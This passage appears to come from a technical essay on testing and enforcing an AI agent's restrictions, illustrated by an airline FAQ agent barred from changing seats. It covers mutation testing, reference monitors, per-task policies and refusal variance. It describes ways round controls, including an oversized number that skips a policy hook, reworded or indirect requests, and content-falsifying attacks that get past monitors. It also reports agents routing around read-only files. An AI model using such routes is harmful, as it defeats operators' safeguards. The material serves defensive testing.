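The remaining support comes from two experimental studies of conventional software that Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite. In both, a test suite's mutation score was a useful guide to how well the suite detected other faults. One study used real faults and the other used faults planted by hand. The competent programmer hypothesis is plausible for an airline's permission list, where the likely mistake is one wrong entry. It is much less plausible for a language model's refusals, because no programmer wrote them and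 nothing suggests that they are one small edit away from correct.

### Deleting the seat restriction

To apply this to her single probe, the developer makes a copy of the real system without the restriction and leaves everything else the same, including the booking database. She then sends "Please change my seat to 14C" several times to each.

Depending on the restriction, the developer deletes it by removing an instruction from the agent's standing text, switching off a filter, or giving the FAQ agent a tool that its permissions had withheld. She can't delete a refusal that the model's maker trained into the model, but she can delete all of the airline's own restrictions and see whether the model still refuses.

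If the seat changes only in the altered copy, the restriction stopped this request. If it changes in neither version, the request didn't test the restriction, perhaps because the model would have refused even without it.

Because the agent's replies vary, one run with the ban and one without are not enough. Suppose the seat changes in all five runs without the ban and in none of the five with it. If the ban made no difference, five changes among ten runs would all occur in the runs without the ban only once in 252 times. The result is harder to interpret if the seat never changes in the runs without the ban. An agent that changes seats in 30 per cent of such runs will still leave the seat alone in all five 17 per cent of the time.

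Several layers of protection can also hide a deletion. If the airline has both a filter and a permission, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so the seat stays the same even though both restrictions work. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes this problem in self-driving cars, whose safety mechanisms often compensate for a planted fault. It proposes counting two kinds of kill. A test weakly kills a mutant if the fault alters the car's control signals, such as the steering angle, without making the outcome less safe. It strongly kills the mutant if the car violates a safety constraint.

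The airline could do the same with its logs. If deleting the filter leads to a rejected call to update_seat, the message got past where the filter used to be, but the permission still protected the seat. To test the permission, the developer can switch off the filter in both versions and delete the permission in only one.

Killing a mutant shows only that the restriction stops the request the tester sent. The message about 14C kills the mutant without "change my seat", but "Could you put me next to my daughter in row 14?" gets past the intact filter. Mutation testing shows whether a test would detect a missing restriction, but finding requests that defeat an existing one takes other methods.

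### Experiments with and without a rule

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports such a comparison. Violations occurred in 62 per cent of the 250 runs in which agents worked with a degraded version of the limits on what they were authorised to do, and in none of the 250 runs in which the original limits stayed available throughout. Both sets had the same task, pressure on the agent, tools and opportunity for unsafe action, so the lack of violations in the second set was not due to agents being unable to do harm.

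*ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow a user's rules, includes a control with no rule. In that control, success fell to between 2.7 and 8.1 per cent on computer tasks, where the successes were lucky guesses, and to zero on robot tasks. An agent that succeeds on this benchmark has therefore almost certainly used the rule.

Some instructions have no effect. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a GPT-4o chat agent that had a different prompt in each of two studies. One instruction appeared in only one of the prompts, and its presence changed nothing.

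Without such a control, a tester can credit a rule for a refusal that the model would have given anyway. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents act on revoked policies that remain in their memory. Agents took the unsafe action in 81 per cent of trials in scenarios with no rule against it and in 12.9 per cent in scenarios with one. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of scenarios also involved different actions. For two of the forbidden actions, deleting audit logs and waiving a second login check, the rates were zero and 0.6 per cent, which Shen and colleagues attribute to trained refusals rather than the rule. They acknowledge that they never ran the same scenario with and without its prohibition.

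Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tested an airline customer-service agent in τ²-bench, a public benchmark, after deleting a 24-hour rule on cancellations. Neither the 50 hand-written tests nor the 90 that a language model had generated from the airline's policy detected the deletion. A fault counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. The pass rate of the hand-written tests rose by six points. The generated tests included none for the deleted clause, and their pass rate fell by four points, which was within the noise. Of seven planted faults, including this one, the hand-written tests detected none and the generated tests detected one.

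Yadav shows that much of this was predictable. If a suite has N tests, and b of the tests that a fault can affect pass before it is introduced, the fault itself can lower the pass rate by at most b/N. Thirteen of the 50 hand-written tests involved the cancellation clause, but only two of them passed before the deletion. Failing both would have lowered the pass rate by four points, well short of the threshold. The agent did better on those 13 tests without the clause, because it had been refusing too much.

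When Yadav removed the cancellation tool, all three previously passing tests that needed it failed. The overall score still rose from 25 to 27 out of 50, because results on other tests happened to improve. A tester who deletes a restriction should therefore compare the results of each probe aimed at that restriction before and after the deletion, and ignore the overall score.

Another of Yadav's faults made the agent transfer every customer to a human. The share of hand-written conversations with a transfer rose from 36 to 84 per cent, but the pass rate on checks of the final database did not fall significantly, because in many tests the correct result was an unchanged database. Tests of a prohibition always have this weakness. For example, an FAQ agent that transfers everyone passes every test of a ban on changing seats, because it never changes one.

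### Mutants of ten agent workflows

Long before there were AI agents, testers were planting faults in access-control policies, the rules that determine who may do what in a computer system. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) cites a 2007 paper by Martin and Xie on this technique, called mutation testing.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied mutation testing to ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, including the airline example. They altered the workflows' agents, tools, permissions and handovers, whereas other researchers mutate prompts, which changes only the input. The workflows had 49 agents and 47 tools. From these, Kahani and Bagherzadeh derived 403 obligations, each a single thing to test: reaching each of the 49 agents, using each of 65 permitted agent-tool pairs, making each of 41 handovers, and probing each of 248 restrictions.

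Fourteen types of small change to the workflows, such as deleting a handover, redirecting a tool or clearing an agent's instructions, produced 1,873 mutants. The airline example alone produced 35. After capping the number of each type, the researchers kept 1,084 mutants. They ran each test three times and counted a mutant as killed if at least two of the three runs met one of these criteria:

- Coordination: the run used different tools, triggered different restrictions or made different handovers than the original had.
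- Outcome: the agent completed a task that it had refused before, or the reverse, or its steps came in a different order.
- Safety: an agent succeeded in calling a tool that the original workflow forbade it to use.

The first of the four test suites imitated a developer's quick check of the agents nearest the entry point. The second covered a random tenth of the obligations. The third imitated a benchmark of task success, with one or two tests for each agent, and the fourth covered every obligation. The table gives their mutation scores in per cent and the number of mutants that could be killed under each criterion.

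| Suite | Coordination (983) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick check | 71.7 | 72.5 | 55.9 |
| Random tenth | 48.8 | 50.6 | 40.1 |
| Task success | 56.0 | 56.3 | 50.3 |
| Every obligation | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three ordinary suites caught only 40 to 56 per cent of the 177 mutants that could lead to a forbidden call. Relaxing a permission does not break anything customers normally ask for, so tests of normal service still pass.

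The perfect scores in the last row follow from the method, because a mutant counted as killable only if at least one obligation connected with the change exposed it, and the fourth suite contained every obligation. That suite would have scored 100 per cent however many mutants escaped all the tests. The counts behind the scores are more informative. Kahani and Bagherzadeh relaxed 126 restrictions so that the agent could use a tool it had been denied. In ten of the resulting mutants, no relevant test produced the forbidden call in two of three runs, even though the suite included a probe aimed at that call.

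Mutants that removed a restriction had the lowest scores, between 19 and 28 per cent under the outcome criterion, which shows how rarely ordinary tests lead an agent to attempt a forbidden call. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definitions, removing a restriction takes away the guard on an agent-tool pair but does not add the pair to the list of permitted ones, so the tool stays uncallable. No forbidden call can result, and none of these mutants counts under the safety criterion. The scores therefore don't measure how many dangerous permissions ordinary tests miss. The paper's introduction describes such a removal as granting the forbidden action, which doesn't fit the definitions.

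Relaxed restrictions are a better measure of danger than removed guards, because they let the agent make the prohibited call. The ordinary suites detected 49 to 62 per cent of relaxed restrictions under the outcome criterion. A removed guard still deserves attention, because it leaves no second barrier if the permitted list later changes.

The rule of two runs out of three suits a study of general faults better than a test of a prohibition, because one forbidden call is enough to show that the restriction is gone. If a relaxed restriction leads to the forbidden call in 30 per cent of runs, the call will appear in at least two of three runs only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for at least one.

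The scores also depend on how the model behaves. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if a model never attempted a forbidden action on its own, the ordinary suites would score zero under the safety criterion. A more cautious model would therefore make a missing permission check harder to notice in ordinary testing, but the check would still be missing if someone attacked the system or the model were replaced.

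All the agents in the study's 29,601 runs used one small, older model, gpt-4.1-mini, which also wrote all the test messages. The ordinary suites were simple imitations of common practice, not suites written by working developers. Kahani and Bagherzadeh expect the ranking to hold for other models and toolkits but have not tested this.

### Mutants of the software that enforces a policy

A permission can fail because the code that enforces it has faults. Shaw tested Oathpost, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy before they run. Oathpost can intercept calls at four points: inside the agent's code, at a gateway in front of a tool server, at a network proxy, and at a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. At each point, the system sends a description of the call to the same central service, which decides whether to allow it.

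Shaw used differential testing to check that the policy means the same thing everywhere. This method gives the same case to several systems that should agree and compares the results. The suite had 186 cases that came with the system and 1,360 that a program generated. In 1,865 comparisons, the gateway, the proxy and the hook reached the same decisions as the check inside the agent's code. In five other cases, the hook never requested a decision because the case contained a whole number of at least 2⁵³ in size, which the hook could not process. Under the default settings it then gave no verdict, so an agent could avoid the policy check on any call by adding such a number to it.

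Shaw then measured how good the tests were by making small changes to the code that intercepts calls. The original tests still passed on 73 of the 149 changed versions, or mutants. They failed on the other 76, but in 55 of those cases only because the mutant sent requests so incomplete that the central service rejected them.

Many of the surviving mutants were harmless, for instance because they deleted information that the request carried twice. But one group revealed a real gap, since no test failed when two of the front ends lost the field that records on whose authority an agent is acting. Every original case with that field also involved one agent acting for another, which those front ends could not express. The tester could see from these mutants that the suite needed a case with the field but without one agent acting for another. Some generated cases had this form, and they caught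 both faults.

Another experiment shows that checking only whether a call was blocked can miss a fault. Shaw made the front ends drop a call's arguments, such as the number of results requested, before asking for a decision. In 97 of the 217 affected cases, the decision stayed the same because nothing in the current policy depended on the missing arguments. In those cases, only comparing the recorded request with the original call exposed the fault. A tester who checked only the decision would have missed it until somebody wrote a rule about those arguments.

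The central service evaluates each request with two separate engines and makes no decision if their answers differ. Shaw mutated the engines as well. Of 343 mutants that loaded, 228 (66 per cent) made the engines give different answers on at least one case, and 86 (25 per cent) survived every case. Five faults in code that both engines share changed both answers in the same way, so they were caught only by cases for which a person had written down the right answer.

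In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran a smaller experiment on software that decides which actions an agent's outside suppliers may carry out. They disabled five safety mechanisms one at a time and ran the same 43 tests each time. The tests used scripted requests and no language model.

| Disabled mechanism | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Removing information the supplier should not see | 2 |
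| Checking that the supplier is eligible | 15 |
| Refusing unauthorised actions | 4 |
| Stopping when an action may already have happened | 3 |
| Remembering completed actions | 2 |

The tests detected all five deletions. But 39 of the 43 tests still passed when refusals of unauthorised actions were switched off, so a developer could see a pass rate of 91 per cent on a system that no longer refused any of them. Waghmare and Sufi argue that one test that fails after such a deletion is more informative than a large number of tests. They also found that their check on whether a new supplier behaves like the old one passes even when there are no tests, because "every test agrees" is then true.

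### Faults that nobody planted

The main objection to mutation testing is that it measures how well tests detect the faults somebody chose to plant. Shaw, who designed Oathpost, its tests and its faults, concedes that the results show that the tests detect "the faults that we thought of". The objection is strongest when the real fault is a restriction that nobody wrote. In the example of the cancelled booking, the FAQ agent moved a passenger to 14C because the restoring tool accepted a new seat number. The developer could delete each existing restriction in turn, and see her tests fail every time, without discovering that the tool allows this.

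One answer is to plant extra restrictions as well as delete existing ones. Suppose a mutant of the restoring tool rejects new seat numbers. To kill it, the tester must find a conversation in which the original tool restores a booking with a new seat and the mutant doesn't. That conversation exposes the violation. Budd and colleagues' proof works the same way. The correct program is one of the nearby alternatives, so a test that separates it from the faulty one exposes the fault. This still works only if one of the planted changes happens to be the missing restriction.

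Planting faults mechanically also means that nobody has to guess which restriction a colleague will get wrong, because a program can relax each one in turn. *Text2NGAC* (2026) used language models to extract access-control policies from written text, then randomly mutated those policies. Its first set of tests could not detect mutants that added a permission, because each test came from a sentence in the text and no sentence mentioned the added permission. The researchers then repaired the checker. Airline tests that come only from the written policy would likewise miss an added permission to use any tool the policy doesn't mention.

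A language model can also look for gaps in the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model reads a program and its tests, then writes a faulty version intended to pass them. If that version passes, a larger set of tests checks whether it is actually faulty. For an agent, the larger set would need an independent way to recognise a broken prohibition, such as comparing the booking database before and after the agent runs.

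The mutation score doesn't measure everything that tests are good for. Shaw's original cases detected 243 of the engine mutants, and adding the 1,360 generated cases raised that to only 249. Yet the generated cases exposed the hook's failure with large numbers, a real defect that the original cases had missed.

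## The case for making the forbidden action impossible

The methods so far all involve running the agent, or the software around it, and observing what happens. To support a claim that a forbidden action will never happen, many security engineers instead want a proof, or at least an argument, that the system's design makes it impossible. They use tests to check that the system matches the design.

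In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) made an early case to the US Air Force for making forbidden actions impossible. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might be a hostile programmer. Specialists called tiger teams tested such systems by trying to break in, and every attempt Anderson knew of had succeeded. Anderson still questioned the teams' value because their results depended heavily on their members' skill. If a team failed to break in, one could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown", much as Dijkstra had said of program testing.

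Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". Proving that a system meets such a requirement is hard because the designers must show they have anticipated every possible threat.

### A monitor that checks every access

Anderson's proposal was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

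- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why a Honeywell system of the time was insecure. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this check whenever it did work for the user. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor too large to analyse, because the operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Security testers had also broken into the operating system in several exercises.

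An instruction in an agent's standing text fails the same requirements. The model that applies the instruction also reads the customer's messages, which can change its response, and nobody can fully analyse a language model. A permission check in ordinary software can meet all three requirements.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into a design principle, complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, checks the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system, such as opening a file. A language model decides any request that the preset rules don't cover, and the monitor reuses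 its answers for the rest of the run. The model can also extend a permission from one resource to everything in the folder above it, so one lenient answer can allow access to many files.

Complete mediation also depends on where the monitor sits. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor on tool calls observes only the actions an agent declares. If the airline's FAQ agent had a tool for running programs, such a monitor would register the request to run a program but might miss the program's writes to the booking database. Kairos isolates the agent and checks everything that goes in or out.

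Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege, is that every program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that somebody must audit. Smith (2012) writes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege has become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation has "failed to thrive".

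### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A permission setting can be an allowlist, which names what an agent may do and refuses everything else, or a denylist, which names what it may not do and permits everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the allowlist and call this principle fail-safe defaults. Their reason is what happens when somebody makes a mistake:

| Mistake | Allowlist | Denylist |
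|---|---|---|
| A missing entry | A legitimate tool stops working and customers complain | A forbidden tool works and nobody may notice |
| A wrong entry | A forbidden tool works and nobody may notice | A legitimate tool stops working and customers complain |

The table is symmetrical, so an allowlist is safer only if missing entries are more common than wrong ones. They probably are, because each new tool is missing from every list until somebody adds it. Suppose the airline builds a tool for restoring cancelled bookings after it has written its lists. An allowlist containing only the lookup tool would stop the FAQ agent from using the new tool, while a denylist containing only update_seat would allow it. How often real denylists miss something would have to be measured.

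An allowlist doesn't help if somebody allows a tool without understanding what it can do. If the developer adds the restoring tool because customers need it, but overlooks that it accepts a new seat number, the list works as written and the passenger still gets seat 14C.

### From every request to every path

Suppose the airline makes the FAQ agent's only database login read-only. The booking database will then reject any write the agent attempts, no matter how the customer words the request or how readily the model complies.

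The original claim was that no request leads to a forbidden seat change. The developer can now derive it from three narrower claims:

1. The database refuses every write from a login without permission to write.
2. The FAQ agent cannot obtain a login that has this permission.
3. No program with such a login will make a forbidden seat change because of something the FAQ agent sends it.

The first two claims don't mention the wording of messages at all. The third doesn't either, as long as the programs are ordinary software. The developer can therefore stop trying to cover all requests and try to cover all paths to the database, which are far fewer and which she can list:

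| Path to the database | What the developer must check |
|---|---|
| The FAQ agent's own login | Every kind of write fails, on every table |
| Other logins | None appears in files, settings or logs that the agent's tools can read |
| The cancelling and restoring tools, which use their own login | Neither can give anybody a new seat |
| The seat-booking agent | It accepts customers from triage and ignores instructions that the FAQ agent adds |
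| Automatic programs, such as a nightly seat assignment | None acts on a field that the FAQ agent can fill in |
| The permission settings | The agent cannot change them |

The first row needs little testing. If three tables hold the booking data, the developer logs in as the FAQ agent and tries to add, change and delete a record in each, which takes nine commands. She needs no language model for this, so the results don't vary between runs. She should then send the same commands from the seat-booking agent's login as a positive control. If those fail too, the database may be down. She has to repeat the checks whenever somebody changes a login, a table or a tool.

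The third row shows that an agent without a credential may still have a way to perform the forbidden action. The FAQ agent cannot write to the database itself, but it can ask the restoring tool, which can. In the fourth row, the outcome may again depend on wording, because the seat-booking agent is itself a language model. The airline could avoid this by having triage pass on only the customer's identity and nothing that the FAQ agent wrote.

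*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) similarly describes an argument based on a monitor as replacing an empirical question, whose answer attackers keep changing, with two engineering questions, whether the policy is right and whether the code is right.

### Proving that no permitted call breaks the rule

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) explains that anyone writing a policy to keep a system in a safe state has to show that every permitted call preserves the intended constraint. If the system starts in a safe state and no permitted call can lead out of one, it stays safe after any number of calls in any order.

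Take the airline's rule from the property-based tests, that nobody may end up with a seat they did not have at the start. In symbols it is B ⊆ B₀, where B₀ contains the combinations of passenger, flight and seat at the start and B those at any later moment. The rule is true at the start because B = B₀. The developer then checks each tool:

- Looking something up leaves B as it is.
- Cancelling a booking removes a combination from B, so B ⊆ B₀ is still true.
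- Restoring a booking adds a combination to B. The rule still holds only if that combination is in B₀, and the tool accepts any seat number.

The proof fails at the third step. This exposes the same fault that the property-based search found, but the search needed a particular two-message conversation to find it. If the developer changes the tool so that it always restores the old seat, the proof fails in a different case. If a customer cancelled last week, her old combination is not in B₀, so restoring it breaks the rule as written. The airline has to decide whether to forbid this, which it may never have considered.

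A proof of this kind covers a model of the tools, and the real code may differ from the model. Anderson therefore asked for both a proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the finished system corresponds to it. *Agenra* (2026) goes further than most on the second requirement. The part of its monitor that checks tool calls is built from functions with proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. The proofs don't cover the surrounding code that translates policies and connects the monitor to the tools. They also can't correct false information. If an attacker changes an address in a company directory, the monitor will correctly apply the rule "send only to the address in the directory" and approve a message to the attacker.

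The policy itself is harder to verify because it usually begins as ordinary prose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that the written rules and the formal policy should lead to the same decision in every state the system can reach. But the written rules seldom define their terms, such as which information counts as sensitive. If the airline's staff handbook forbids "unauthorised seat changes", somebody has to decide what authorises a change before the policy can be verified.

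### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a system's steps as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism can use information about what has happened so far, but not about what will happen next or what would have happened in another run.

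Let σ be a run, meaning a sequence of steps, let σ[..i] be its first i steps, and let A(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each run separately. A system obeys it if A(σ) is true for every run σ that the system can produce.
2. Later steps cannot repair an unacceptable beginning. If A(τ) is false for some finite run τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
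3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If A(σ) is false, there is some i for which A(σ[..i]) is false.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens, for example "The FAQ agent never calls update_seat." The monitor can also take past actions into account. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages once it has read a file, and the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one.

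Suppose the airline allowed the FAQ agent to change a seat as long as it changed the seat back before the conversation ended. This policy violates the second condition because the monitor cannot determine, when the agent makes the change, whether the agent will reverse it. To guarantee that no change is left in place, the monitor has to block every change, which is stricter than the airline wanted.

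"Every customer who asks for a human eventually gets one" violates the third condition, because the transfer could always still happen later. A limit of 30 seconds would make it a safety property, but a monitor couldn't enforce it, because the time would run out even if the monitor stopped the agent. The three conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a rule.

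Limits on information flow do not meet the first condition. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline whose reservation clerks may cancel a booking if they can supply the passenger's name, but may not print the list of everyone on a flight. A monitor can easily block the command that prints the list, but keeping a clerk from learning who is on board is much harder, because a clerk who tries a name and gets an error learns that this person has no booking.

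An agent's refusals can reveal information in the same way. Suppose somebody asks the FAQ agent about Bob's booking, and the agent replies, "I can't discuss that booking." If the agent would have replied "There is no booking under that name" had Bob not been on the flight, then the refusal reveals that he is. A monitor with access only to this conversation cannot detect the leak, because the conversation doesn't show what the agent would have replied otherwise. According to Schneider, monitors that are supposed to prevent information flow actually enforce some stricter policy that rules out the flow. The airline could enforce such a policy by preventing the FAQ agent from looking up anyone except the customer, so that its reply cannot depend on Bob's booking.

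A developer can also combine monitors. Schneider shows that several monitors running together enforce all their policies, so the airline can keep its rules about seats, refunds and personal data separate and check each one individually.

### Whether an agent can gain a permission

The argument about paths assumes that the FAQ agent's permissions stay the same. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why this matters by asking whether there is any way that O'Hara could access file X. The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, can change who may make such changes, and so on.

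Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a program could answer such questions automatically. They described a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each checks that certain permissions are present, then adds or removes permissions, rows or columns. For example, a file's owner can use a command to let somebody else read it. A permission leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell where it was not before.

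"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no procedure can decide, for every system that keeps its permissions in a table and changes them by commands, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each row of the table stands for one cell of the machine's memory tape. The rights in the row record the symbol in that cell and, for one row, the state of the machine. Each command carries out one step of the machine. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no program can predict whether that will happen for every machine.

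Harrison and colleagues emphasised that the result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system. They also showed that a procedure exists if each command makes only a single change to the table. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected an error in the related proof of how hard this restricted problem is. A procedure also exists if commands cannot create new rows or columns, but it may take impractically long for a large table.

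The airline's workflow is small enough to check completely. Each of its six agent-tool pairs is either permitted or not, so the permission table has at most 2⁶ = 64 possible states. If nobody can change the table while the agents are running, the developer only has to read it. If agents could pass permissions to one another, a program could still check all 64 states. Proving that a right cannot leak becomes much harder if an agent can create helper agents and give them tools, because the table can then grow without limit. A developer who wants such a proof therefore has a good reason not to let agents create helpers in this way.

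### A policy for each task

The FAQ agent has one job, so its permissions can stay fixed. A general-purpose assistant needs different permissions for different tasks. Sending money is right if the user asked it to refund somebody, but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine, developed mainly at Google, that writes a new policy for each request.

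Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy that describes permitted sequences of tool calls. This model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions an attacker has planted in an e-mail or on a web page cannot influence it. Ordinary software then checks each call the agent makes and allows it only if the calls so far, including the new one, could be the start of a permitted sequence.

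For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, and permits a payment only to Acme and only for an amount that matches an invoice on the list. A plain allowlist of tools would have to permit payments of any amount to anyone. If a request refers to a document the agent has not yet read, such as a to-do list, the policy leaves a gap that the model fills in after the agent fetches the document.

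Code cannot check conditions that depend on meaning. If the user asks the agent to summarise a document and e-mail the summary to Alice, the code can check that the agent read the document and is sending one e-mail to Alice. Sapien uses a language model's yes-or-no answer to check that the e-mail is a faithful summary. An attacker may be able to make the model give the wrong answer, but the other conditions would still apply, so the false summary could go only to Alice.

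Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon has 108 longer ones. Instead of measuring how often an agent fell for an attack, they assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every yes-or-no check. They then looked for any sequence of calls that the policy permitted and that achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each kind of policy prevented:

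| Attacks | Allowlist of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7 to 86.8 | 93.2 to 95.2 |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4 | 64.6 |

These figures don't depend on the agent's willingness to refuse, so they are more useful than an ordinary success rate for judging a restriction. They are not proofs, though, because for attacks that the simpler checks could not settle, the researchers relied on a language model to search for a way through and then on their own judgement.

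More than four fifths of the successful attacks on each set depended on the meaning of what was written, such as false content in a file or message that the agent was allowed to write. On Toolathlon, another 16 per cent of the successful attacks worked because the model had written a looser policy than necessary, for example by permitting changes anywhere in a folder when the task involved one file.

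Agents complete almost as many tasks with the policies as without them. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On Toolathlon, their success rate was within four percentage points of the rate without a policy. But the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy takes time. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that short programs that check a call's arguments and the database's state can even raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they stop it from making changes it could not undo.

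### Protecting an object and protecting a purpose

The main objection to this approach is that a permission protects only the object it names. In a 2026 study, coding agents often completed a task despite a read-only file. A read-only setting guarantees at most that nobody changes the file. If the owner locked the file to prevent some result, the setting doesn't block other ways of producing that result.

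The airline can run into this even if its database permissions are perfect. Suppose the FAQ agent looks up row 14 and tells a passenger, "14C is empty, so you can sit there once you are on board." The agent has made no forbidden call, and the database has not changed. The read-only login is enough if the airline only wanted accurate records, but it does not help if the airline wanted to stop passengers from taking seats they had not paid for.

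Defenders of the approach reply that such failures come from protecting the wrong object, and that developers can fix them by moving the protection closer to the outcome. A ban on update_seat misses the restoring tool, but a check on every write to the booking table covers both tools. Schneider likewise says that anyone who writes a rule against sending messages has to find every way the system can send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". This takes a lot of work, but a path stays closed once someone closes it, whereas a model trained to refuse one wording of a request may accept the next.

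The reply works best when tools are narrow. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a call to send money includes the recipient and the amount, so a policy can limit both. A call that runs an arbitrary program could do almost anything, and checking its arguments cannot establish what it will do. For their Toolathlon tests, they removed one such tool and required the policy to specify which commands the agent could run in a terminal.

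The reply is weaker where the purpose depends on meaning. In the experiments in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the monitor's policy permitted every attack that got past it, and all of these attacks falsified content in the same task. Of 156 attacks, 2 succeeded with one small model and 12 with a larger one. The monitor determined which attacks could succeed, but their success rate still depended on the model. The paper recommends leaving the content of reports to human reviewers.

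A proof also doesn't establish that the list of paths is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that designers who think only about protection mechanisms can end up with "false confidence in the system as a whole", particularly if nobody can break the mechanisms. If nobody had listed the nightly seat-assignment program, it could still assign the passenger seat 14C, even though all nine of the developer's database commands would fail as they should.

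## Do reworded and indirect requests get the same answer?

One test per class is enough if the agent gives every message in the class the same answer. The FAQ agent could fall short of this in three ways:

- The same words may get different answers on different runs. The agent refuses "Please change my seat to 14C" on Monday and changes the seat on Tuesday.
- The same request may get a different answer in other words. The agent refuses that message but obeys "Could you put me in 14C instead?"
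- An indirect request may succeed where a direct one fails. A passenger writes, "My daughter is in 14B and she hates flying alone," and the agent moves him to 14C.

If only the first kind of variation occurs, the tester can pick one message from each class and repeat it. If the second occurs, she needs many wordings, and if the third occurs, she can learn little about hints from direct requests. Most of the studies that measure such variation use harmful requests, which a model's maker has trained it to refuse. They show how refusals vary, but not how often a model would break an airline's rule about seats.

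### The same words, sent again

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. Another language model classified each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one classification over the 20 runs.

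For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, a single run agreed with the majority of the 20 runs on 92.5 per cent of requests. Larsen compared single runs with the majority of five runs at the same temperature. They agreed on 98.7 per cent of requests at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness, and on 90.3 per cent at the highest temperature tested.

Agreement with the majority is a lenient measure for a prohibition. If a model refuses 17 times and complies three times, a single refusal agrees with the majority even though the prohibition failed in three runs. By a stricter measure in Larsen's data, the prohibition fails if the model complies even once, which happened in 454 pairs of request and model, about 13 per cent of the total. For the median pair among these, a user would need two attempts on average to get the model to comply, so a few repeats would expose the failure.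 But 31 per cent of these pairs would take more than five attempts on average, and a single test would miss those failures more than four times in five.

Verdicts varied much more on some subjects than on others. Of the requests involving copyright, 89 per cent got the same verdict in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. Larsen suggests that verdicts vary more where it is unclear what counts as harm. If business rules work the same way, the FAQ agent will be most consistent on a plain order such as "Please change my seat to 14C", which is the message the developer tried.

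Lowering the temperature helps only partly. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran identical prompts 100 times each and found failures in about 5.5 per cent of runs at temperature zero and 7.6 per cent at temperature one. Even at zero, the text may differ between runs because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can depend on what else the machine is processing.

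Newer and larger models vary too. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran coding agents four times on each safety test case, which pairs a task with the software that operates the agent. The table gives percentages. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of clean runs from cases where the agent failed at least one of the other three runs.

| Model | Failures in a single run | Cases with a failure in four runs | Clean runs from a case that also failed |
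|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1 | 25.4 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.0 | 59.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.9 | 67.4 | 18.6 |

Most cases gave the same result in all four runs, so a single run is informative. But its result is wrong often enough to matter when the claim is that something never happens.

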